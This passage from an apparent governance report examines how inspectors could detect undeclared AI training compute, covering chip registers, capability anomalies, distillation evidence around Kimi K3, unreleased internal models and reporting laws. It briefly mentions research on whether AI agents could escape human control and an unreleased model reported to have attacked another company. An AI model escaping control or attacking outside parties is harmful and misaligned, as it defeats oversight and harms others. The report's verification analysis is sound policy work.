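The smallest run that Shavit's system can be sure to detect depends on how many chips are outside it. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is 660,000 H100-equivalents, which could supply 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP if they ran together for 90 days at 35% utilisation. These chips belong to many buyers, so using them all for one run would be difficult. But a state that gathered 3% of them would have as many chips as the state in the example declared. Examining released models would remain useful under Shavit's system, because the logs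 contain nothing about chips missing from the directory.

### Registers and location checks in 2026

Nothing like Shavit's directory exists yet. The measures closest to adoption are national anti-smuggling measures, which concern a chip's location more than its use. Malaysia has required permits for shipments of US-designed AI chips since 2025. In the United States, the proposed Chip Security Act would require companies to verify where exported chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: inspections of the buyer's premises, statements by the company, and signals from the chips.

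With the last method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. A slow reply is harder to interpret, since a busy network may have caused the delay.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, arguing that the technology was untested and might not be feasible. Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

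On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's was the last approval needed. The bills are not yet law. One would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

Location checks would make it easier to count the chips in each country, at least the new ones. They would not show who was renting a chip or what it was computing. For example, a chip in Malaysia would pass every location check even if a Chinese developer had rented it for a year.

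### When the type of chip is better evidence

Suppose the state in the example has declared only Hopper chips, and the new model's starting weights match a Blackwell with 152 cores. This mismatch in chip type doesn't depend on the number of training tokens, the length of the run or the utilisation, so the developer can't explain it by saying that the run took a year.

A type mismatch is stronger evidence than a quantity mismatch when three conditions hold. The register must cover rented chips as well as owned ones, since otherwise the use of a foreign cloud could easily explain the mismatch. The developer must have created the starting weights itself rather than taken them from another model. Analysts must also have ruled out the possibility that AMD chips produced the same pattern. The mismatch is then good evidence that somebody left a chip out of the register, even with an estimate of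 10^26 FLOP, which was inconclusive when compared with the total stock.

A mismatch in chip type may come from only one chip, and it disappears once the state declares a single Blackwell. A quantity mismatch is therefore closer to the violation itself under a treaty that limits large training runs. An export-control agency may care more about a type mismatch, since one restricted chip in the wrong place can be a breach.

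Checking chip type and total compute together can reveal a discrepancy that neither check would catch alone. Suppose the state's declared 20,000 H100-equivalents consist of 19,000 H100s and 400 B200s, and forensic analysis matches the model to a B200. The state has declared B200s, and its total stock is large enough to supply the estimated compute. But 400 B200s could supply only 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, a third of the low end of the 10^26 estimate. Either the developer created the starting weights on the B200s and did most of the training on H100s, or it had B200s that it did not declare. Examining its training logs would establish which explanation is correct.

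## When a model is more capable than its declared compute explains

An estimate of a model's training compute usually depends on a token count that only the developer knows. Analysts can roughly check the estimate against the model's test scores. If a developer declares 10^25 FLOP and the model performs like models trained with 10^26, either the declaration is wrong or the developer got unusually good results from its compute. Analysts can run this check on any model they can query, even without its weights.

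To measure how far a model's capability exceeds what its declared compute explains, analysts need a scale of capability, a trend line relating capability to compute, and an estimate of how fast that line shifts as developers become more efficient.

### Building the trend line

A single benchmark is a poor scale, because within a year or two the best models score close to 100% on it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale with this formula:

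score = σ(α × (C − D))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting these values to all 1,324 known scores lets analysts compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI updates as new models appear, uses the same method.

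The second formula relates capability to training compute, *F*:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same recipe. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's score. For comparison, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65.

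A model that scores Δ units above the line performs as if it had exp(Δ/*k*) times its declared compute, so an excess of 0.3 units looks like six times the compute. But *k* ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three Llama generations. The same excess would look like 12 times the compute at the lowest *k* and 4.5 times at the highest.

Models also scatter around any such line. In late 2025 the ten most capable models were within about 0.2 units of each other, which corresponds to a factor of 3.3 in compute. Developers have different specialities. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, so an analyst who tested mostly coding would overrate them. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models because these draw on another model's compute as well as their own. A distilled model tends to lie above a line fitted without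 them, even if its developer declared every FLOP.

### Why old trend lines mislead

Developers need less compute every year to reach a given capability. Ho and colleagues put the reduction at about sixfold a year, but their estimates ranged from no reduction to fiftyfold. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the models that reached each score with the least training compute and finds a yearly reduction of 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on the averaging method. The post's overall estimate is 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. Commenters objected that later models may have trained on the benchmarks and that reasoning models shift some compute from training to answering. Both would make the fall in training compute look faster than it was.

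Suppose a trend line from mid-2025 implies that a certain score takes 10^26 FLOP. In mid-2026 a developer declares 10^25 FLOP for a model with that score.

| Assumed yearly reduction | Compute the score implies in mid-2026 | Ratio to the declared figure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10^26 | 10 |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.7 |
| 20-fold | 5.0 × 10^24 | 0.5 |
| 50-fold | 2.0 × 10^24 | 0.2 |

A tenfold anomaly nearly disappears at the central estimate of Ho and colleagues. At 20-fold, the developer looks inefficient.

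Prices support the same conclusion. Epoch AI's September study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

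This is the cost of running a model, so an inspectorate can't simply substitute 13 for 6 in the calculation above. Running costs also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. They can even fall because a developer spent more on training to make a small model good enough to replace a large one. Still, much of the fall probably comes from smaller models that match older, larger ones, and these often take less compute to train.

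Roodman and Bye found that costs drop fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by 66% a quarter, and that the rate halves after two years. At the early rate, costs fall almost ninefold in six months, so a company six months behind the leaders may look remarkably efficient when it is only following the usual pattern.

Other ways of measuring prices give quite different rates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that prices fell five- to tenfold a year. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, adjusted the posted prices of 3,208 models for quality and found that they fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about twofold.

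According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. A line fitted to the earlier period would therefore flag many ordinary models. An inspectorate should refit its line at least every few months and compare a new model with others released around the same time.

Nobody appears to have measured how often this kind of test would wrongly flag an honest developer. The nearest figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who used their scale to look for sudden accelerations in AI progress as a whole. In simulated data with no acceleration, their method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time. They recommend the method only for picking out cases to investigate.

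### Four explanations and how to test them

A large anomaly that survives an up-to-date trend line has four main explanations:

| Explanation | Main test | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden compute | Check training logs, chip records and cloud bills against the declaration | Complete logs that lead from the random starting weights to the released model |
| Distillation | Search the other company's account records, and compare the two models' answers | The model does equally well where the supposed teacher refuses to answer |
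| Better methods or data | Train small models with the developer's recipe and with a standard one | The recipe gives no advantage |
| Contaminated benchmarks | Test the model on new, unpublished questions | The scores hold up |

Only hidden compute necessarily means that the developer's declaration is wrong, although distillation may break the other company's terms of service.

Analysts can count the active parameters of an open-weight model, so the developer can't have hidden a larger network. The undeclared compute must have gone into more training tokens, heavier post-training, or work that left no separate trace, such as generating synthetic data.

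If a developer shares its recipe, an inspectorate can test the claim of better methods with fairly little compute. It trains one series of small models with the new recipe and another with a standard one, then compares how much compute each needs to reach the same result. But the test may overstate the savings for large models, because a technique that halves the compute a small model needs may save a smaller share for one a thousand times larger.

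Contamination means that benchmark questions, or close copies of them, got into the training data. The inspectorate can test for it with new questions, but should give them to several other models too, since the new questions may simply be harder than the old ones. Contamination can also distort the measured gaps between models without changing their order. When Zhu excluded benchmarks with signs of contamination, the ranking barely changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the measured rate of price decline moved by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of the headline figure. Analysts need to know how far apart the models are, so they should not treat a stable ranking as evidence that contamination is harmless.

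Analysts should also give every model a similar amount of computation per answer. A developer that tests its own model at maximum effort and its rivals' models at normal settings can create an anomaly without any cheating in training.

### Detecting distillation from the teacher's side

In the original form of distillation, a small student model learns from the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. A company that distils a competitor's commercial model can usually train only on the text of that model's answers.

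The teacher's developer can search its records for customers who do this. Signs include many accounts sharing a payment method, requests that arrive in synchronised bursts, and thousands of near-identical prompts on the skills a developer would want to copy.

Anthropic published the most detailed account of such a search in February 2026, accusing three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. The evidence included network addresses and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic said it detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

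OpenAI made a similar accusation that month in a memo to a US House committee. OpenAI said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions by using third-party routers that hid where the requests came from.

Records like these can show who sent the prompts, but not what they did with the answers. A company might send a rival's model a million prompts just to evaluate it. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI published an error rate, and both have a commercial interest in the outcome, so an inspectorate would want to examine the raw logs itself.

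If each exchange averaged 5,000 tokens, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would amount to 17 billion tokens, or 0.06% of a 30-trillion-token training run. That much distillation data is negligible for pre-training but could matter a good deal in post-training, where developers use far fewer examples and choose them carefully.

### Detecting it from the student's side

The simplest clue is a model that identifies itself as another model. In the personal blog post *Being Second Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper*, ignacyr (2026) states that Moonshot's Kimi K3 identifies itself as Claude 15% of the time, but doesn't make clear where the figure comes from. Even a reliable figure would be weak evidence that Moonshot queried Claude, because a developer can pick up text by Claude from the web.

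Similar writing styles are somewhat better evidence. In 2025 Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-written text, trained three classifiers to recognise several major model families and accepted a verdict only when all three agreed. They wrongly attributed just 0.04% of texts from known models, and they classified 74% of the texts by DeepSeek's R1 as OpenAI's. But an investigator needs to know how often a model trained without any OpenAI outputs would happen to write like OpenAI's models, and the 0.04% error rate doesn't measure that. The *TokenPrint* experiments showed that shared training data also makes outputs alike, so two developers' models might resemble each other because both developers bought the same dataset, even if neither copied from the other.

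Copied quirks are harder to explain away, especially if the teacher's developer planted them. The developer could give suspicious accounts a few distinctive, harmless errors and then look for them in the new model. It could also watermark the teacher's outputs by slightly favouring certain words. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez et al., 2024) reports detecting training on watermarked text, with a p-value below 1 in 100,000, even when that text made up only 5% of the training data. But the developer has to apply the watermark before the copying starts, and the copier may be able to weaken it by paraphrasing the answers.

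Gaps in a model's abilities can also be clues to how it was trained. Early users of Kimi K3 found it oddly weak at cybersecurity for a model so good at programming. One suggested that Moonshot had trained it on answers from Anthropic's Fable, which refuses many cybersecurity requests. Another thought Moonshot might have left cybersecurity material out of its training data. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* relays both ideas, and nobody has yet ruled out either.

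### The Kimi K3 accusation

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion total parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reported Moonshot's claim that the model performed "competitively" with Fable 5, then the most advanced model widely available.

Six days later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made two accusations on X. One was that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic's leading frontier model* (2026) quotes him as saying that Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation, which switched quickly between ways of accessing US models to avoid detection.

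In the other accusation, Kratsios said that Moonshot had bought servers with Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, and had "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models", according to Stan (2026), in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*. He said only "likely", so it remains open whether Moonshot trained K3 on them.

Kratsios referred to "information" but didn't publish any, and several researchers pointed to the lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

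Fable had been public only since 1 July, and Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute and co-founder of Snorkel AI, told TechCrunch that two weeks was too short to distil that much data, train a model and release it. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI argued that distillation matters less as Chinese models approach the frontier and training shifts to reinforcement learning. If distillation were enough, Lambert said, anyone could catch up with K3 by training on its outputs. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3 challenged the idea that Chinese models advance simply by learning from American ones. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI and so has little reason to flatter a competitor, also didn't think distillation could explain K3's performance.

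The timing argument is strong against the claim that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers. It is much weaker against the claim that Moonshot had nearly finished the model and used Fable's answers in the last two weeks of post-training. It also doesn't apply to older Claude models, and Anthropic had accused Moonshot five months earlier of distilling those. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude was part of the story but "nothing close to the whole story", which seems the most plausible reading of the public evidence.

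*Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议：并非蒸馏复刻现有模型* (李, 2026) reports that Moonshot denied distillation on 21 July, before Kratsios's post. Huang Zhenxin, who heads Moonshot's enterprise business, said that K3's improvement came from original architecture and that the model was not a distilled replica of an existing one. His denial does not rule out some use of another model's answers. After the accusation, Moonshot employee Randy Xia joked that training a new frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness world record, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼：15天蒸馏出前沿模型？那得申报吉尼斯了*.

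The Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "entirely unfounded". China's Ministry of Commerce later said that they lacked any evidence and amounted to a double standard, because many US companies had distilled Chinese models. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by a Georgetown University research centre, the ministry also defended distillation as common practice in both countries. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded that the United States should embrace Chinese AI instead of banning it.

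More evidence has since emerged about the chips than about distillation. Ferreira relays a report by The Information that Moonshot used Blackwell chips at two Chinese companies and, because neither had enough, had to link eight-chip servers across data centres. Schwartz reports in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that the US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. In November, Unemployment Labs found the Blackwell trace in K3's starting weights, which fits Kratsios's claim about the type of chip but can't confirm that the chips were in Thailand.

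### Was K3 an anomaly at all?

Much of the surprise about K3 came from individual benchmarks. It ranked first on Arena for front-end coding, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). K3 looks less unusual on a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz cites a preliminary, unofficial score that puts it exactly on the trend line for Chinese models, about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Moonshot also ran all its own benchmarks at maximum effort.

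That trend relates capability to release date, so it can't show whether K3 did unusually well for its compute. Judging that requires a compute estimate, and early estimates were too low. Mowshowitz inferred about 50 billion active parameters from K3's use of 16 of its 896 experts for each token. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *On Kimi K3* later gave the figure as 104 billion, because the experts that process every token turned out to be very large. With 30 trillion training tokens, 50 billion active parameters gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and 104 billion gives 1.9 × 10^25. An analyst who used the lower figure would have overestimated K3's efficiency by a factor of two. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, that error equals about 0.12 units, or nearly three months of progress at the frontier.

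Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* claims that changes in architecture, training and data made the model about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. That would be a modest gain compared with a sixfold yearly reduction in the compute needed. Huang Zhenxin claimed more specifically that a new optimiser (the procedure for adjusting weights during training) makes training on 20 trillion tokens as effective as training on 40 trillion. Other laboratories could test the optimiser claim on small models.

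### How far one anomaly should move an investigator

Suppose a new model performs as if it had been trained with five times its declared compute. The inspectorate has ruled out measurement error and an outdated trend line, and assumes for simplicity that one of the four explanations accounts for the gap. The starting beliefs and the probabilities of such a large anomaly are invented for the example.

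| Explanation | Belief before | Chance of an anomaly this large | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden compute | 10% | 50% | 16% |
| Distillation | 30% | 40% | 39% |
| Better methods or data | 40% | 20% | 26% |
| Contaminated benchmarks | 20% | 30% | 19% |

The inspectorate calculates the last column by multiplying the two percentages in each row and dividing the result by the sum of all four products, 0.31. The probability of hidden compute rises by more than half, but the odds are still about five to one against it. The likelihood ratio is only 1.7 because the other explanations also produce large anomalies.

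Now suppose the model does just as well on new, unpublished questions. If the chance of that result is 10% with contaminated benchmarks, 80% with distillation, and 90% with better methods or hidden compute, the probability of contamination falls to about 3%. The probability of hidden compute rises only to 21%, since most of the probability moves to distillation and better methods. To raise it to 50%, the inspectorate would need evidence about four times as likely with hidden compute as without it, such as a cloud bill for chips the developer never declared.

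## Models that are never released

An investigator who has neither a model's weights nor any of its answers can't estimate its compute or identify its chips, however good forensic techniques become. The training runs that are most important to catch under an agreement are also the least likely to end in a release. For example, the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would make any run above 10^24 FLOP illegal, so publishing the resulting model would reveal the violation.

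### What developers keep to themselves

Companies often use a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it, and never release some models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and Pistillo, 2025) calls such use "internal deployment" and says that its governance appears to be absent.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have internally deployed unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. People at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models in-house.

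According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026. Six weeks later the company announced the model and gave it to a small group of partners for cybersecurity work. Four months after staff first used it, Anthropic still had not made it generally available (AI Futures Notes, *Beware delaying public deployment*).

In August Anthropic disclosed another internal model, "Model 2". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to trusted partners. Anthropic's staff used Model 2 heavily for coding and generating data, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

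A delay before release has precedent. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023. Model 2, by contrast, has no planned release.

Analysts who rely on published weights are further behind. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. That comparison leaves out models that companies use only internally. If the best closed models had spent six weeks in internal use before outsiders could try them, the lag would be about five and a half months.

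A company can keep a model private and still declare its training, and these companies may have met every reporting duty they had. But these cases show how little outsiders can learn from releases, since nobody seems to have discovered any of the private models by examining a released one. The public found out about Mythos from a data leak, which Fortune (2026) reported in March, 12 days before Anthropic announced the model. Other unreleased models became known through a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and through a break-in at Hugging Face.

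### What each level of access supports

| Access | What an examiner can still do | What the examiner loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | Test lineage and chip type, count parameters, estimate the compute of the final run | Abandoned runs, and where the chips were |
| API only | Measure capability with chosen questions, check a claimed identity, look for distillation | Parameter count, chip type and weight comparisons |
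| Outputs only | Show that a certain ability existed by a certain date | Control over the questions |
| Nothing | Look for chips, electricity use, payments and witnesses | All model forensics |

An examiner who can only send a model questions through an API, a paid connection to it, has to start from test scores to estimate its training compute. These estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of three, so a run would have to use about nine times the compute that the declared chips could supply before the examiner was almost certain to notice.

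Safeguards on the public version of a model may also block some of its abilities. Anthropic released one model both as Fable 5, with safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos 5, without those safeguards, for a few partners. An examiner with an ordinary Fable account would underestimate the model's abilities in those fields. API tests therefore give a lower bound on capability, even when the developer isn't trying to deceive anyone.

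An examiner who has only a model's outputs learns still less. A published proof doesn't show how many attempts the model made, how much people helped or how much computation went into each answer, so it can't support an estimate of training compute. It can contradict a developer's denial that it has a model that strong. Outputs may become the usual evidence if companies adopt an idea Mills describes and keep frontier models in-house while selling products built with them.

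### Traces in later models

A hidden model can leave traces in models its developer releases. For instance, Anthropic uses Model 2 to generate data, so later Claude models may have learned from it.

Lineage tests may help if the developer made two or more released models by pruning or fine-tuning the hidden one, because an analyst with only one descendant has nothing to compare it with. A test such as AWM could match two descendants to each other, which would suggest an unpublished parent if neither descended from the other. The match would not show how large the parent was or how long the developer trained it.

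If the developer trained the released model only on the hidden model's answers, the released model's weights contain no inherited pattern to find. The released model may perform better than expected for its compute, but a model from an honest developer may do so too.

Traces of a hidden model in later models are a reason to ask about it, but a poor way to estimate how much compute its training took. Suppose a developer trains a hidden teacher with 10^26 FLOP, then trains a student with 50 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens. A perfect estimate of the student's training compute would be 6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a seventeenth of the teacher's.

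### Seized and stolen weights

Investigators can sometimes obtain weights without the developer's consent. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* warns that foreign adversaries may steal internal models, so a rival state could obtain a copy. Courts and prosecutors can use legal means such as subpoenas. California served one on OpenAI in September as part of an investigation that covers the Hugging Face incident, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

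An analyst who obtained weights this way could run every test that works on an open-weight model. The analyst could also get the token count from training logs seized with the weights.

But investigators first need a reason to search. In California they had one because an unreleased model had attacked another company, but a model used quietly for research would attract no attention. The developer can also hide or destroy the evidence quickly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Seizure is therefore better for confirming a suspicion than for finding undeclared training.

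### Duties to report internal use

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. If a developer of such models has annual revenue above $500 million, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of them. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, and are exempt from public-records requests.

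SB 53 does not require anyone to register a training run or report its compute. Developers must publish a transparency report only when they make a model available to a third party. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small for a company that can fund a run of 10^26 FLOP. Such a run takes about 56 million H100-hours at half the chip's peak speed and would cost about $112 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

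Confidential reports are harder to police than public ones. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could make that complaint because anyone could look for the documents, whereas only the state can notice that a confidential summary is missing. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of the law, concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate what companies report. New York and Illinois have similar frameworks, so they may face the same problem.

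The European rules depend even more on release. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must give the EU's AI Office a report on each model before placing it on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that the report must describe how the developer has used the model, including to develop other models. That could reveal months of internal use before a release, but a model that never reaches the market may never get a report.

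Whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that is never released is open to dispute. Apollo Research points out that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Recital 97, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts some models used for purely internal processes, but not models with systemic risk, which should always be subject to the Act's obligations. Recitals guide how courts interpret a law but don't create duties themselves, so a developer could contest that statement about systemic risk.

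In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) list unclear scope among the main gaps in such laws. They contrast AI with medicine, where companies must submit trial protocols to the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. An equivalent AI rule would apply from the start of training, as in the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose how their internal models relate to their public ones, how the internal models score on a few benchmarks, and what share of internal computing they use. Developers would give the sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outsiders. The relationship between models would be especially useful for forensics, because a developer that admits distilling a public model from an internal one has acknowledged the internal one, and an inspectorate can then ask how much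 compute training it took. The proposed capability disclosures don't include training compute, so a treaty would have to add it.

### Whistleblowers

A dishonest developer can leave a model out of its reports, but its staff may know about it. SB 53 prohibits retaliation against "covered employees" who tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but the term includes only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who runs the cluster and the accountant who pays the cloud bill may know more about an undeclared run, but they would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

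Mills's sources show that people will talk to a reporter about unreleased models at American companies. A secret state project would probably leak less, because its staff could face prison for leaking. A truthful whistleblower may still have little proof, but a hash of the weights file would let inspectors recognise the model if they later found it.

### Confidential access for evaluators

In early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the nonprofit evaluator METR access to their most capable internal models and shared confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows that outsiders can examine unreleased models at several rival companies at once and publish their conclusions without needing the companies' approval.

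The arrangement was a limited check because it was voluntary. Each company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its information, and could redact what it had shared. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected how hard it resisted redactions. A tester quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) similarly said that outsiders have to stay on good terms with the companies.

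METR was studying whether AI agents could escape human control, but an inspectorate looking for undeclared training would have to check that the company had shown it every large model. The set of models in use can change during an inspection, as Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview eight days into METR's four-week assessment. Inspectors would need to compare the company's list of models with its chip logs and ask about any large block of compute that the listed models didn't account for. They would also need a legal right to enter, since a company that was hiding a model could refuse a voluntary assessment.

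### Will developers stop publishing weights?

Unemployment Labs could find Blackwell fingerprints in six Chinese models only because the developers had published the weights. If such findings lead to penalties, developers, especially those with something to hide, will have a reason to stop publishing them.

Suppose 20 developers publish their models, and four of those developers used undeclared chips. After the first penalties, three of the four keep their next models private. Only one of the 17 models still published comes from a violator, so the apparent violation rate falls from 20% to 6%, although nobody has stopped using undeclared chips.

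AI Futures Notes tentatively suggests that safety rules triggered by a model's release, such as SB 53's transparency report, may delay releases and so widen the gap between internal and public models. The author is mainly worried about an AI takeover, but a wider gap would also leave inspectors with less to examine. Governments sometimes delay releases directly too, and the author cites US export controls on Fable and restrictions on GPT-5.6 as examples.

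But publishing weights has commercial and political value that developers won't readily give up. A company behind the frontier can win users who would never send their data to its servers, and other developers can build on its model. More than half of the 46 Nvidia models that Chang and colleagues examined started from Alibaba's Qwen. Publishing also helps a government that wants other countries to adopt its technology.

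So far, accusations have not stopped the releases. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1-Pro about four months after the White House accused it of using restricted chips. But that was before Unemployment Labs published its findings, so the release doesn't show how developers will respond to forensic evidence.

Commercial value does not guarantee a release, however. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* analysed 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between 2018 and 2026. It notes that these companies have sometimes delayed models in the EU and UK or not released them there at all. Whatever their reasons, they were willing to postpone or give up sales in large markets. A company can also earn much of a model's commercial value by selling API access while keeping the weights private.

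Forensic evidence is likely to become scarce first among the leading developers. They can sell access at a high price, and AI Frontiers argues that a company whose AI speeds up its own research has a strong incentive to keep it private. Export-control agencies can probably expect companies behind the frontier to keep publishing weights for some time, although these companies may learn to remove the hardware fingerprint. A treaty inspectorate can't rely on a violator to publish anything, but it could avoid rewarding secrecy by requiring developers to report from the start of training and by punishing an undeclared run more severely if the developer also concealed the model.

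### What a clean record is worth

The less likely a violator is to release its model, the less a clean forensic record should reassure an inspectorate. Suppose the inspectorate believes there is a 20% chance that a state has carried out a large undeclared run. Suppose also that its tests would catch 90% of such runs if the state released the model, that they never raise a false alarm, and that they find nothing.

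| Chance that a violator would release the model | Chance of a violation after a clean record |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 10% | 19% |

A clean record is real evidence of compliance for a company that publishes nearly everything it trains, but almost none for a secret state project. For the state project, even tests that caught every released violation would lower the last figure only from 18.5% to 18.4%. An inspectorate that reports a clean record should therefore name the models it examined, give its level of access to each, and state how likely it thinks a violator would have been to release the offending model.

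## What nuclear forensics and environmental sampling teach

Nuclear inspectors have used traces to find undeclared activity for more than 30 years. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, used samples of dust, waste and plutonium in its cases against North Korea, Iran and Syria. Each time, inspectors found within months that the samples did not match the state's declaration, but the argument over what the state had done went on for years.

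### North Korea's plutonium

A reactor produces plutonium inside its uranium fuel, and a state that wants a plutonium bomb has to chemically separate the plutonium from the used fuel. In May 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that in 1990 it had separated about 100 grams, too little for a bomb, in a single operation, or "campaign". *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) describes three ways in which the IAEA's measurements contradicted this.

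The first concerned dates. Plutonium comes in several isotopes, versions of the element that differ in mass. One of them, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero, so the ratio of the two gives the time since separation, *t*, in years:

americium-241 ÷ plutonium-241 ≈ 2^(*t*/14.3) − 1

The ratio is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. Inspectors had wiped the insides of the sealed boxes where staff handled purified plutonium. The ratios in those samples pointed to campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

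The waste didn't match the plutonium either. If both had come from the same fuel rods, they would have contained the same proportions of isotopes, but the share of plutonium-240 differed. The IAEA also calculated that the fuel had received more irradiation than North Korea declared, which implied more plutonium.

None of this showed how much plutonium was missing. If North Korea had reprocessed extra fuel from a small research reactor, the missing amount was a few tens of grams at most. If it had taken rods from its larger reactor, the amount could be several kilograms, enough for a bomb.

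North Korea replied that waste from a small experiment in 1975 had mixed with the newer waste, and that the IAEA had misjudged how irradiation varied within the reactor. Albright reports that some US and IAEA officials thought these explanations might account for a few of the discrepancies, but not the measurements from the sealed boxes. A discrepancy alone was not damning. The IAEA said at the time that states make many reporting mistakes and that closer investigation normally clears them up.

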